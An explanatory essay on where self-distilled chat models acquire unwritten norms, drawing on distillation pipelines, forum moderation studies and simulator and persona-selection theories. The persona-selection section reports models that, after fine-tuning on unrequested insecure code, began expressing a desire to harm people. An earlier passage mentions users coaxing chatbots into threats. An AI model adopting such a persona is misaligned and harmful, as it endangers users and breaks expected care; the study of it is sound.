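# Where a self-distilled chat model gets norms that no one wrote down

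## What a self-distilled chat model is and where unwritten norms can enter

A chat model is a language model that answers a person in turns, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Developers usually make one in two stages. In pre-training, they run a very large amount of text through a network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves, and it usually takes a lot of human work. For example, *Lighthouse* (2026), an account of building a chatbot for civil rights archives, mentions high-quality data, expert annotators and human feedback.

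Two operations matter for what follows: sampling and fine-tuning. In sampling, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which makes the model more likely to produce similar text.

In self-distillation, a developer trains a model on outputs or probabilities that the same model produced, usually with extra text in its prompt. When the aim is for the model to behave the same way without that text, researchers call it context distillation. A chat model made this way may depend very little on human-written answers or human ratings, but it will still have habits about when to apologise, which requests to decline, and whether to defer to the user or argue.

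### From a frame to a chat model

The developer first chooses a frame, the text placed before a dialogue to indicate what kind of document the model is continuing. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (Thomas, 2025) uses a short paragraph introducing a transcript of a conversation between a helpful bot and a human, followed by a line labelled "User" with a request in it and an empty line labelled "Bot". A capable base model continues this as it would any transcript, with words that such a bot would plausibly say.

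The frame indicates a genre, a kind of document with its own roles, purposes and habits, such as a help-desk chat or a forum thread. Each genre implies a persona, the character whose words the model is predicting, with its own traits and habits. In a chat model, the persona that answers the user is the Assistant. Longer frames, such as the fourteen sample conversations that Anthropic used in 2021, name the Assistant and also include examples of its replies.

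Next the developer samples thousands of dialogues. The model may write both sides, or only the replies to a list of requests. It would normally continue past the end of a reply and write the user's next line, so the program stops generation at a stop string, a piece of text such as the label "User". Many samples are useless. *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (2024) describes a method for training service agents on conversations that language models generate, after filtering out those that are off topic or poor.

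Finally, the developer deletes the frame from the surviving dialogues and fine-tunes the original model on what remains. The model now answers as the bot did, but without the frame. Most of the change comes from removing the frame and filtering the dialogues, since in theory a model trained on its own unfiltered samples, with the frame still in place, learns nothing new on average.

### What people do and what people enforce

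*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of and back with social sanctions. The difference matters for a machine that learns from text. In the paper's first experiment, 139 visitors to a hospital came back to their cars and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the experimenters had covered the garage with litter, 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when the garage was clean. The visible practice differed between the two conditions, while the general disapproval of littering was presumably the same.

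A text predictor trained on a written record of the littered garage would learn the 41% directly, because its training rewards getting frequencies right. It would learn the rule against littering only from traces such as a scolding, an apology, or a sign on the wall. When people enforce a rule with a look, or by deleting the offending message, the record contains no trace of the enforcement, or only a gap.

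The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social pressure keeps in place and which nobody needs to write down. Newcomers learn these rules by being corrected, gossiped about or excluded when they break one, which doesn't happen to a base model in pre-training. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes training as a "statistical registration of a normatively structured linguistic environment" and argues that the model does not acquire normativity from it. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) makes a similar distinction between conforming to a norm, as an image-captioning program does when its captions match the reference captions, and actively following one.

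*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses the term "emulated regularity" for what the model ends up with, a human pattern that it reproduces without the social maintenance that produced the pattern. The paper's example is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which the prompt listed the answers of several imaginary participants, who all gave the same wrong answer to a question that the model could answer correctly by itself. In many cases the model dropped its own answer and followed theirs, even though the participants were only lines of text and could not disapprove of it for disagreeing. Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, made the model do this less, which suggests that the tendency came from pre-training.

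There is also evidence that base models are better at predicting what people actually do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained one from the same provider. The study used 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. It gave each model the history up to the decision and measured the probability the model put on each choice. The base model predicted the human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, where textbook solutions describe people fairly well, the post-trained models did better by about four to one. Bargaining is very different from manners, and the post-trained models in this study had typically been trained on preference data. A self-distilled model might behave more like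 the base model, but that is a guess.

A norm, as the term is used here, is a regularity in a speaker's behavior that someone could state as a rule about what people do or ought to do. This definition is looser than Anagnou and Salge's, under which a chat model alone with one user has no norms because nobody in the conversation has ever maintained any. The looser definition is more useful for asking where the model's habits came from. An unwritten norm is one that the trained model follows even though no prompt, principle, example or filter set by its developers states or shows it. The most likely candidates are what *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls implicit norms, which have no standard wording in a community, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Developers who list principles will tend to leave these out.

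### How much people wrote down

Several research groups in 2022 and 2023 tried to turn a base model into an assistant with as little human writing as possible. Their models are long out of date, but their published prompts and filters show what people supplied.

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used a method called Self-Align, which gave the base model LLaMA-65b sixteen written principles for an assistant codenamed Watson, along with five worked examples. Under one principle, Watson steers users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics; under another, it admits when it does not know something. For each request, the model first wrote "internal thoughts" about which rules applied, and then a reply. People wrote fewer than 300 lines in total, including the principles, the examples and the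 prompts that seeded the requests. After filtering, 258,878 pairs of requests and replies remained. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on these pairs without the principles, examples or thoughts, but they kept a short introduction in the prompt describing a "helpful, ethical and reliable assistant".

Some norms of the finished model, Dromedary, are hard to trace even though its rules are in plain view. Asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, Dromedary replied that as an AI language model it was unable to give specific instructions, and then offered a numbered list of points about the law and ethics. None of the written principles calls for that opening or the list. Both appear in a worked example about who will be president of the United States in 2025, where Watson says it doesn't know and offers numbered information instead. None of the five examples contains a harmful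 request. The most likely explanation is that the model reused the format of an admission of ignorance for moral refusals, although no one had written a rule telling it to.

Self-Instruct, an earlier method on which Self-Align builds, had no rules of conduct. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked instance. Their program showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks", collected the new tasks it produced, and then had it fill in inputs and answers, which yielded about 52,000 instructions. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. Afterwards, its score on 119 unseen tasks, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. A version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had human-written training data,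 scored 40.8. One of the group checked 200 of the generated examples and found that only 58% of the answers were correct, so the training probably passed on the habit of answering more than it passed on knowledge.

The prompts may also have passed on some manners. The fixed prompt that elicited answers includes a task about turning down a job offer, with a model email that thanks the recruiter warmly and hopes to stay in touch. Another prompt contains a customer-service exchange in which the agent apologises for cancelling an order. Wang and colleagues used these examples to demonstrate a format, but the examples also show how to decline and how to apologise.

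Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, reversed the procedure. They started with 502,000 passages that people had written on the web, treated each as an answer, and had a model guess the instruction it would satisfy. They used 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers as seed data. A model fine-tuned on these seed pairs then rated every new pair on a five-point scale, and about 42,000 reached the top band. Without this selection, adding more data did not improve the model. The new answers therefore kept the wording of web writers, but the model trained on the seed pairs determined which of those writers the final model would imitate.

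A bare frame such as the one Thomas describes requires less writing than any of these. *Magpie* (2024) goes further and gives a model only the formatting marks that come before a user's message, and the model then writes the user's request itself. But Magpie needs a model that has already been post-trained, so the marks elicit norms that someone trained into it earlier.

Self-distillation is still used, now often to teach skills. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a question and an expert's demonstration, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. On a set of tool-use problems, the starting model solved 42% unaided and all of them with demonstrations, so the teacher began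 with an advantage over the student. The model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, which ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' answers failed to do. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method to move knowledge from a prompt into the weights. Such training doesn't limit the transfer to the intended skill or fact, so if a demonstration makes the teacher more curt, the student will tend to become more curt too.

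### Choices left in a pipeline without rules

Even a developer who writes no principles and no examples has to make decisions, and each can carry a norm.

Speaker labels and descriptions are the clearest example of how unwritten norms can enter. Thomas's introductory paragraph says that the bot always gives a useful reply, which is nearly a rule against refusing. Sun and colleagues preferred the name Watson to Dromedary at the sampling stage, partly because it took up less room in the prompt. Watson is also the name of Sherlock Holmes's loyal companion and of IBM's quiz-playing computer. The model may have picked up associations with either, but that is conjecture. For questions about the model's own identity, the group added 910 pairs adapted from the Vicuna project, whose chatbot had learned from conversations with ChatGPT.

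Technical settings such as stop strings and length limits determine how long a turn lasts and who speaks next. Sun and colleagues capped Watson's replies at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The resulting model tended to answer too briefly, so they added another round of training to make it more talkative. The cap may well have contributed to the short answers, though they do not name it as a cause.

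The choice of topics affects which norms the model practises and learns. Sun and colleagues generated one set of requests from general seed tasks and another from twenty types of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those needing legal expertise or knowledge of the future. The prompt contained the same sixteen rules for both sets, but the general set drew mostly on the rules about reasoning, working step by step and creativity, while the difficult set drew more on those about reciting known facts and balancing opposing views.

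Filters can remove situations where a norm would apply from the training data. Wang and colleagues removed instructions that mentioned images, pictures or graphs, because a text model usually cannot handle them. This is sensible, but it leaves few instructions in the fine-tuning data that call for a polite reply that the model cannot draw. People also still choose norms when a model does the labelling. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model supplied the labels for training a chat assistant, but people had decided that the assistant should be helpful, harmless and honest. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

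### Corpus, frame and selection

An unwritten norm can enter from three places. For example, a model may apologise before it declines a request, although nobody asked for apologies. The habit may come from the corpus, if people usually apologise when they decline things in writing. It may come from the frame, if the word "helpful" or the label "Bot" led the model to write like a customer-service agent rather than a blunter librarian or forum regular. Or it may come from selection, if a quality filter discarded curt refusals and kept courteous ones.

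These sources depend on one another. A frame can only bring out speakers that the model has learned from its corpus, and a filter can only choose among the dialogues produced with that frame, so the finished model's behaviour does not show which source a norm came from. To find out, a developer would have to change one source and hold the others fixed, for instance by changing the label on the transcript while keeping the same base model and filter, and then check whether the apologies still appear.

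## Which norms help desks, moderated forums and chatrooms leave in text

A base model's corpus contains many kinds of documents in which one person asks for help and another answers. People at help desks and in moderated forums and chatrooms do work similar to a chat assistant's. Each setting has its own norms, and the settings differ in how much of those norms ends up in text that a web scraper can collect.

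Someone whose laptop loses its wireless connection after an update might ask how to restore it at a help desk, on a moderated forum and in a chatroom.

### Help desks

A help desk agent answers customers on behalf of a company. The agent did not cause the problem, usually can't change the rules, and may have a supervisor who reads the transcripts. A typical reply would be: "Thank you for getting in touch, and I'm sorry for the inconvenience. Please restart the laptop and choose Reset Network in Settings. If that doesn't help, our warranty policy requires an inspection, which you can book on our support page." Only the second sentence is about fixing the connection. In the others, the agent apologises for a problem someone else caused, gives a policy as the reason for an inspection, and names an official channel to use if the scripted fix fails.

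A good help-desk reply is courteous, stays within what the company has authorised, and moves the case towards a close. Arguing with the customer is a failure even when the customer is wrong. Guessing is also a failure, because the company may have to honour what the agent promises. A supervisor privately corrects an agent who breaks these norms. A customer who swears may get a scripted warning before the agent ends the chat. All this is common experience of service work, but nobody has measured it the way researchers have measured forum norms.

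Little help-desk chat reaches the open web. Companies keep transcripts in private systems because they contain names, addresses and account details, and publish troubleshooting guides and FAQs instead. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 formats. Its "Customer Support" format covers material that an organisation writes for a general audience, such as a troubleshooting guide. Such guides still contain deference to policy and referrals, but few apologies, because they aren't replies to an upset customer.

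### Moderated forums

On a forum, members ask and answer in public, and volunteers called moderators can remove posts or ban people. Readers who find the page through a search engine years later matter as much as the person who asked. A member might first respond to the laptop question by asking for the exact model and version number. Then a member posts a fix with a link to the manufacturer's notes, and the laptop's owner replies, "Thanks, that worked!" A moderator deletes the thank-you and closes the question as a duplicate of one from March. No one has apologised or been rude. A good turn on a forum stays on topic, cites a source and adds something new.

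Some of this moderation leaves a trace. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, a question closed as a duplicate usually stays online with a link to the earlier one. When a moderator removes a comment on Reddit, a collection of separately run forums called subreddits, the site replaces the comment's text with "[removed]".

In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) recovered the text of removed Reddit comments by recording comments as people posted them and checking a day later which ones moderators had removed. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they collected 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 large subreddits. This total excludes about a million removed replies to comments that were also removed, because moderators often delete a comment's replies along with it, whatever the replies say.

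For each subreddit, the group trained a classifier, a program that predicts whether that subreddit's moderators would remove a given comment. They then ran all 100 classifiers on all the removed comments to estimate how each community would have treated comments posted in the others. The group took the comments that nearly all the classifiers predicted would be removed and sorted them by topic. Three people read samples from each topic and named the norm that the comments broke. The group repeated this process for comments that only one cluster of subreddits, or only one subreddit, would remove.

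"The Internet's Hidden Rules" reports eight norms that held across almost all the subreddits studied, 21 that held in some clusters and 15 that belonged to single subreddits. Moderators almost everywhere removed slurs, personal attacks, pornographic links and abuse of moderators. In a cluster of 18 subreddits, including one for simple explanations, they also removed comments that only expressed thanks. Moderators in another cluster, of 43 subreddits, removed comments that hedged too much, and those in a small cluster removed comments that only acknowledged a good point. Moderators of r/AskReddit removed thanks and links to Wikipedia, although no written rule forbade either.

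Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that a thank-you is useful to two people and noise to everyone else trying to follow the discussion. That reason doesn't apply to a chat assistant, which has one reader. A chatbot that praises each question and qualifies each claim would break several of these norms, so it is unlikely to have picked up those habits from forums that enforce them.

The evidence for these narrower norms is limited. The classifiers had an average F1 score of 71.4%, which combines how many removals a program catches with how often its predicted removals are right. The three readers could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. They also saw each comment without the conversation around it, so they could not tell whether a moderator had deleted a thank-you because of what it was thanking someone for. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*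 (2021) criticizes the dataset for leaving out this context and offers another that includes it, along with the type of violation.

### Written rules and the rules that moderators apply

Many subreddits also publish their rules. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, collected 34,342 rules from archived pages of 2,281 subreddits, covering 2011 to 2023, and had a language model sort them into twelve types. The model agreed with the majority of three human coders on 67% of a test sample, so the shares below are approximate. Rules against off-topic or low-effort posts were the most common type, at about a quarter of the rules counted across monthly snapshots. Rules about harassment and civility made up about an eighth. After writing their rules, communities changed these two types least and rules about enforcement most.

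Rulebooks tended to grow and seldom shrank, and newer communities often started with a ready-made set. A recent scrape of Reddit may therefore contain more explicit rules than an old one, if the scraper keeps them. Subreddits usually put their rules in a sidebar, and tools that extract the main text of a page often discard sidebars.

Even a complete rulebook would not be enough to reconstruct what moderators do. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of predicting removals in 97 subreddits, using the removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected. A small language model trained on each community's past removals had an F1 score of 0.81. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. The rules did help in the fantasy football subreddit, where they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to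 0.48, but the model trained on past removals scored 0.82 there.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons. Most violations are things like insults and spam, which ChatGPT already treats as unacceptable. For the more specific rules, it's often unclear from the official wording what moderators will count as a breach. In the politics subreddit, for example, the phrase "do you speak english" strongly predicted removal because people used it to accuse one another of being Russian agents, which an outsider couldn't learn from a rule about civility.

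### The survivorship effect

The model that did best in that comparison had learned from the removed comments. Most such comments are missing from a base model's training data, because scrapers usually collect pages after moderators have deleted them. The data is a sample of what moderators left up, which changes the norms the model can learn.

Suppose 10% of the comments people post on a forum are rude. If moderators remove nine in ten of the rude comments and nothing else, about 1.1% of the remaining comments are rude. If they remove only one in ten of the rude comments, the share is about 9.1%. A model that predicts the remaining text well will produce rude comments at roughly the same rate. In the first case, it will write like a member of a very civil forum, but it will have seen few examples of what happens to people who are rude.

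The same text could come from a forum whose members are polite by temperament and whose moderators do nothing. In Cialdini and colleagues' terms, scraping preserves the descriptive norm (what people do) but loses much of the evidence for the injunctive norm (what people approve of). A model trained on this text should be good at following a forum's manners but worse at stating them or responding when a user breaks them. This prediction follows from how the data arise, and none of these studies tests it on a model.

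Moderation falls well short of removing every trace of rule-breaking. Chandrasekharan and colleagues point out that moderators don't see every comment, so some violations stay up. Scrapers sometimes collect a page before a moderator reaches it, though most removals in that study happened within a day. Replies to a removed comment can also survive, including ones that scold its author or quote the offending line.

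Voting is another filter that leaves little text behind. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled *The Pile*, a well-known public training corpus, from 22 sources. About 10% of it consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the group used net upvotes as a sign of a page's quality. Reddit users' votes therefore helped decide which outside pages a model would learn from, but the pages don't show those votes.

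Moderators leave one kind of explicit record, the message that tells a user why a post was removed. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, found 11.8 million of these explanations on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, in 61,261 subreddits. They came from moderators' personal accounts, shared team accounts and bots. Users who heard from a bot were more likely to keep posting without further trouble than users who heard from a person or a team. This may be partly because bots deal with simpler violations, such as formatting mistakes.

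The bots' messages have a recognisable style. In one that Chandrasekharan and colleagues reproduce, the bot says that a submission has been removed, gives the rule, explains how to post the image correctly, adds "I am a bot, and this action was performed automatically", and refers questions to the moderators. Years before ChatGPT, self-described bots on Reddit were politely turning people down in messages like this, citing a policy and naming an official channel. These messages could be one source of the way chatbots refuse, but this is conjecture.

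### Chatrooms

A chatroom has regulars, newcomers and usually a few operators who can remove people. Messages scroll past quickly and several conversations run at once, so a good turn is short. When the laptop question appears, one regular writes "update day lol, every time". Another asks "which card", and a third says the answer is on page one of the manual, "the page nobody reads". Half a minute later somebody adds "reload the driver" and goes back to an argument about keyboards. In about twenty words, the newcomer has received a working answer, a joke at their expense and a lesson about reading the manual first.

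Most enforcement in these communities is informal. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020), a study of comments on the programming site Stack Overflow, points out that breaking a norm, unlike breaking a rule, doesn't always bring punishment. In a chatroom, people tease or ignore someone who breaks a norm, and an operator steps in if that fails. Teasing appears in the log as ordinary text, but a question left unanswered on purpose looks the same as one that nobody noticed.

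The main public example in training data is the archive of IRC chat channels where people get help with Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Gao and colleagues included it because live chat is more spontaneous than other social media. Nobody edits the logs afterwards, so they should preserve the brevity and jokes of chat better than a moderated forum's text preserves its manners. But the group discarded system messages, such as lines announcing that somebody has joined or left. If they also discarded the notices that an operator has thrown someone out, a banned user's messages stop partway through the log without explanation.

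The Ubuntu logs also look very different from a dialogue between one user and one assistant. They interleave many speakers, and the average document in the Ubuntu part of the Pile is about 545 KiB long, compared with about 2 KiB for Stack Exchange. A prompt that introduces one human and one helpful bot probably makes a model less likely to produce text in this genre, though that depends on how the prompt's framing affects the model's choice of genre.

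Finished chat models do not adopt chatroom manners by default. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) uses 38 artificial group chats in which the participants follow an unstated local norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions in one word or not comforting people who complain. Eight models each wrote the next message, and another model judged whether it fitted the norm. With an ordinary instruction to continue the chat, the models followed the norm in 33% of cases on average. When the prompt mentioned that a repeated local pattern might be relevant, the average rose to 46%. Claude Fable 5 rose from 47% to 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 37% to 84%.

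The starting scores are low partly because the group kept only chats where a standard assistant's reply would break the norm. The jump for the two best models is more informative, because it shows that they could work out the local norm from the transcript but often used their usual manner when they weren't given a hint. A base model might well tease the newcomer, but the results don't show how one would continue these chats, because all eight models had been through post-training.

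### How much of each genre is in the training data

Wettig and colleagues measured the mix of formats in a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens, and how that mix changes under two popular quality filters, which score pages and keep the best. FineWeb-Edu gives higher scores to educational pages, and DCLM-fasttext to pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.

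| Format | Share of the web corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

A small classifier assigned these labels, so differences of a tenth of a percent mean little. The scheme has no category for chatrooms. Forums are much more common than customer support on all of these measures. Before filtering, the ratio is about eleven to one if both kinds of forum are counted.

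In the last column, a filter that selects text resembling GPT-4's conversations tripled the share of question-and-answer forums and cut the share of customer support by more than half. On the surface, then, a chatbot's answers resemble forum answers more than support pages. Part of the rise in forums may come from the filter's reference collection, which also included posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The filter also compares words and pairs of words, which reflect subject matter as well as manners.

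Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, give a second estimate for forums. In a different English web corpus, they counted about 314 billion tokens of "Interactive Discussion", roughly a tenth of the total across their nine main categories. The figure is loose because a page can belong to several categories or none. They also trained small models on one category at a time. The model trained on discussions did noticeably worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning than those trained on instructions, descriptions or opinion pieces, and adding discussions to a mixture of the better categories lowered the average score. A developer who chooses data by such scores may remove a lot of forum text, along with its norms, without considering manners.

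People who assemble a corpus source by source can choose to include forums and chatrooms. In the Pile, Stack Exchange accounts for 5.13% of the text, Ubuntu IRC for 0.88% and Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and entrepreneurs, for 0.62%. These figures include repeats, since a model sees all three sources twice in one full pass. Newer collections make similar choices. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text that includes Stack Exchange, discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Ubuntu's chat logs since 2004. One reason they give is that forums contain questions and answers over several turns, which can teach a model to follow the structure of a conversation.

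Neither corpus lists private help-desk transcripts among its sources. The companies that train the largest models rarely publish their training data mixtures, and some may have licensed such transcripts.

### The "customer service voice"

People often complain that chatbots talk in a customer service voice. Like help desk staff, chatbots apologise readily, cite policy and refer people elsewhere. They may have learned these habits from help desk text, but none of these studies tests that conjecture.

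Support pages make up less than 1% of the web corpus, and most of them are guides without a second speaker, which is some evidence against the idea that a chat model gets its voice from support chats. But a rare genre can still matter a great deal if the prompt resembles it, and a transcript between a "User" and a helpful "Bot" looks more like a support chat than like a forum thread. A model could also combine the voice from other sources, such as business email, companies' public replies to complaints, and the removal notices that Reddit's bots post.

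Or little of the voice may come from the corpus. Sample exchanges in a prompt can produce it, as Wang and colleagues' examples may have done, and in ordinary post-training, human raters may prefer polite answers. Other links between genre and habit are just as uncertain, such as the ideas that chatbots learned from forums to cite sources and that they are long-winded because chatrooms make up so little of their training data.

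The direct test would be to train two base models, leaving support pages and similar business writing out of one's training data, then distil both the same way and compare how often they apologise. This takes a lot of compute at any useful model size. Tools that trace a model's output to particular documents need less, but their evidence is less certain.

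## How a prompt selects a kind of document and a speaker

Support pages are rare in web text, but a prompt that resembles a support chat could still make the model write like a support agent. This is because the text before each word contains clues about the kind of document and its writer. If a reply opens with "Thank you for contacting us", the writer is probably not a chatroom regular, so phrases that support agents use become more likely in the rest of the reply.

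Simulator theory is the best-known account of this process. It treats a base model as a general rule for continuing text, and the speakers in the text as things the rule generates. On this view, the rule itself has no manners, much as the laws of physics have none even though they govern both polite and rude people.

### Simulators, authors and characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) took the theory's vocabulary from earlier writing on the forum LessWrong. The simulator is the base model together with the program that samples from it, and the characters it generates are simulacra. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals if the text portrays someone who has them, but the simulator has none. Users who coax a chatbot into making threats have found another character, since there is no truer voice to uncover.

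The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object at the start, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, so many objects remain possible throughout. If the person asks for the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that, in the same way, many speakers are still possible after a short frame, and each sampled word rules some of them out. A chance choice of words early in a dialogue can therefore affect the speaker's manners for the rest of it.

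*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the narrower claim that a model predicting text sometimes forms a partial representation of the likely author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation influences what the model writes next. Researchers can test this claim by looking inside a network.

Andreas demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. One type of author believes one set of statements, a second type believes a different set, and a third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 ten-statement articles without author labels. When the network generated new articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% with only the third. Early in an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from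 the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, 89% of the statements that followed were ones that type believes.

Articles in the encyclopedia contradict each other, but most are internally consistent, so a network has to keep track of the author to predict them well. Similarly, in a web corpus, help-desk agents thank people and some forum moderators delete thank-yous, but a single page usually follows one custom.

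For larger models, Andreas cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions. But the professor prompt stated the aim of answering truthfully, so the experiment is evidence that describing a speaker changes the model's behaviour, and weaker evidence about norms that nobody mentions. Andreas also warns that such experiments find only narrow parts of an author's state, and that some web text comes from automated processes with no intention behind it.

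### The persona selection model

Andreas and Shanahan et al. write mainly about base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to finished assistants. They propose that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of these, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, places these refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas".

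*The persona selection model*, the version posted on a forum for discussion, states the idea more formally. Pre-training produces a probability distribution over personas, and each post-training example is then evidence about the Assistant. Personas that would have given the example's reply gain probability, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and chance still affect which version of the Assistant appears.

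Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which training a model on one habit changed others. When researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that inserting a security hole unasked suggests a malicious character, while doing so on request suggests an obedient one. In another experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds went on to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. It said that the United States has 38 states, although the bird names contained no information about that.

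Shanahan and colleagues offer a way of talking about chatbots but take no position on whether a network contains explicit representations of its characters. Andreas claims that networks represent at least some properties of a writer. Marks and colleagues go further and predict how training will change behaviour.

They also differ on whether the hidden person is the author of the text or a character in it. A kind novelist can write a rude shop assistant. Similarly, a transcript of a helpful bot may suggest both a polite bot and a company demonstrating its product, and the company would probably choose an exchange that went smoothly. A model could then learn from this framing that problems get solved and users are grateful. That pattern would come from the implied company's choice of exchange and have little to do with the bot's character.

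### The genre mixture

The same reasoning applies to genres. Let C be the frame, x a possible continuation and g a genre. Then

P(x | C) = Σ_g P(g | C) × P(x | g, C)

The term P(g | C) is the probability that the document belongs to genre g, given the frame. P(x | g, C) is the probability that a document of that genre, with that frame, continues with x. The symbol Σ sums the products of these two terms over all the genres. The formula can describe a network's output even if the network doesn't carry out this calculation step by step.

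Suppose someone asks how to restore a laptop's wireless connection, and the frame doesn't make clear where the exchange takes place. The frame's author then opens the reply with "thanks for reaching out". The numbers below are invented. The prior is the probability of each genre before the greeting, and the posterior is its probability afterwards.

| Genre | Prior | Chance of the greeting | Prior × chance | Posterior | Rate of referring people to an official channel |
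|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Forum | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Chatroom | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The products sum to 0.028, and dividing each one by that total gives the posterior. The expected referral rate is the sum of each genre's rate multiplied by its probability. Before the greeting, this is (0.2 × 0.40) + (0.5 × 0.10) + (0.3 × 0.02), or about 0.14. With the posterior probabilities, it is about 0.31.

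With the greeting added, the model is more than twice as likely to refer the user to official channels, because such greetings and referrals are common in the same genre. The person who added the greeting may only have wanted a friendly tone, but it also changed a norm that nobody mentioned.

The formula also shows how a few stock phrases can make a rare genre the most probable one. Suppose the help desk has a prior of only 0.01, which is closer to its share of the web, and that each of its stock phrases is ten times as likely there as anywhere else. One phrase in the frame raises the help desk's probability to about 9%, two raise it to about 50% and three to about 91%. This assumes the phrases occur independently within each genre. In practice, people who use one stock phrase tend to use others, so the rise would usually be slower.

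Filtering can have the same effect as prompting. If a developer left the greeting out of the frame, sampled many replies, and kept only those that began with "thanks for reaching out", 71% of the kept replies would again be from a help desk, and 31% would refer people elsewhere. A developer who filters for a friendly opening may therefore be selecting a genre without knowing it.

### Separate genres or a continuum

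The formula is mathematically true for any way of sorting documents, even an arbitrary one such as the number of commas. It becomes a theory only if we assume that a manageable number of recognisable genres explains most of the behaviour, that each genre has fairly stable norms, and that a frame works mainly by changing the genres' probabilities. The last assumption is the hardest to check because C appears in both terms. A frame that describes the bot as patient might make the help-desk genre more likely, or it might make the speaker more patient within the genre the model was already continuing. The output alone may look the same either way.

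Genres also lack clear edges. A company employee answering complaints on Reddit writes partly like a help-desk agent and partly like a forum member. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses an integral, a sum over a continuous range, instead of a sum over separate types. Its hidden variable is the speaker's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. *R²A* (2026) uses a similar integral to split a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and acting it out, and notes that the two need not be separate parts of the network.

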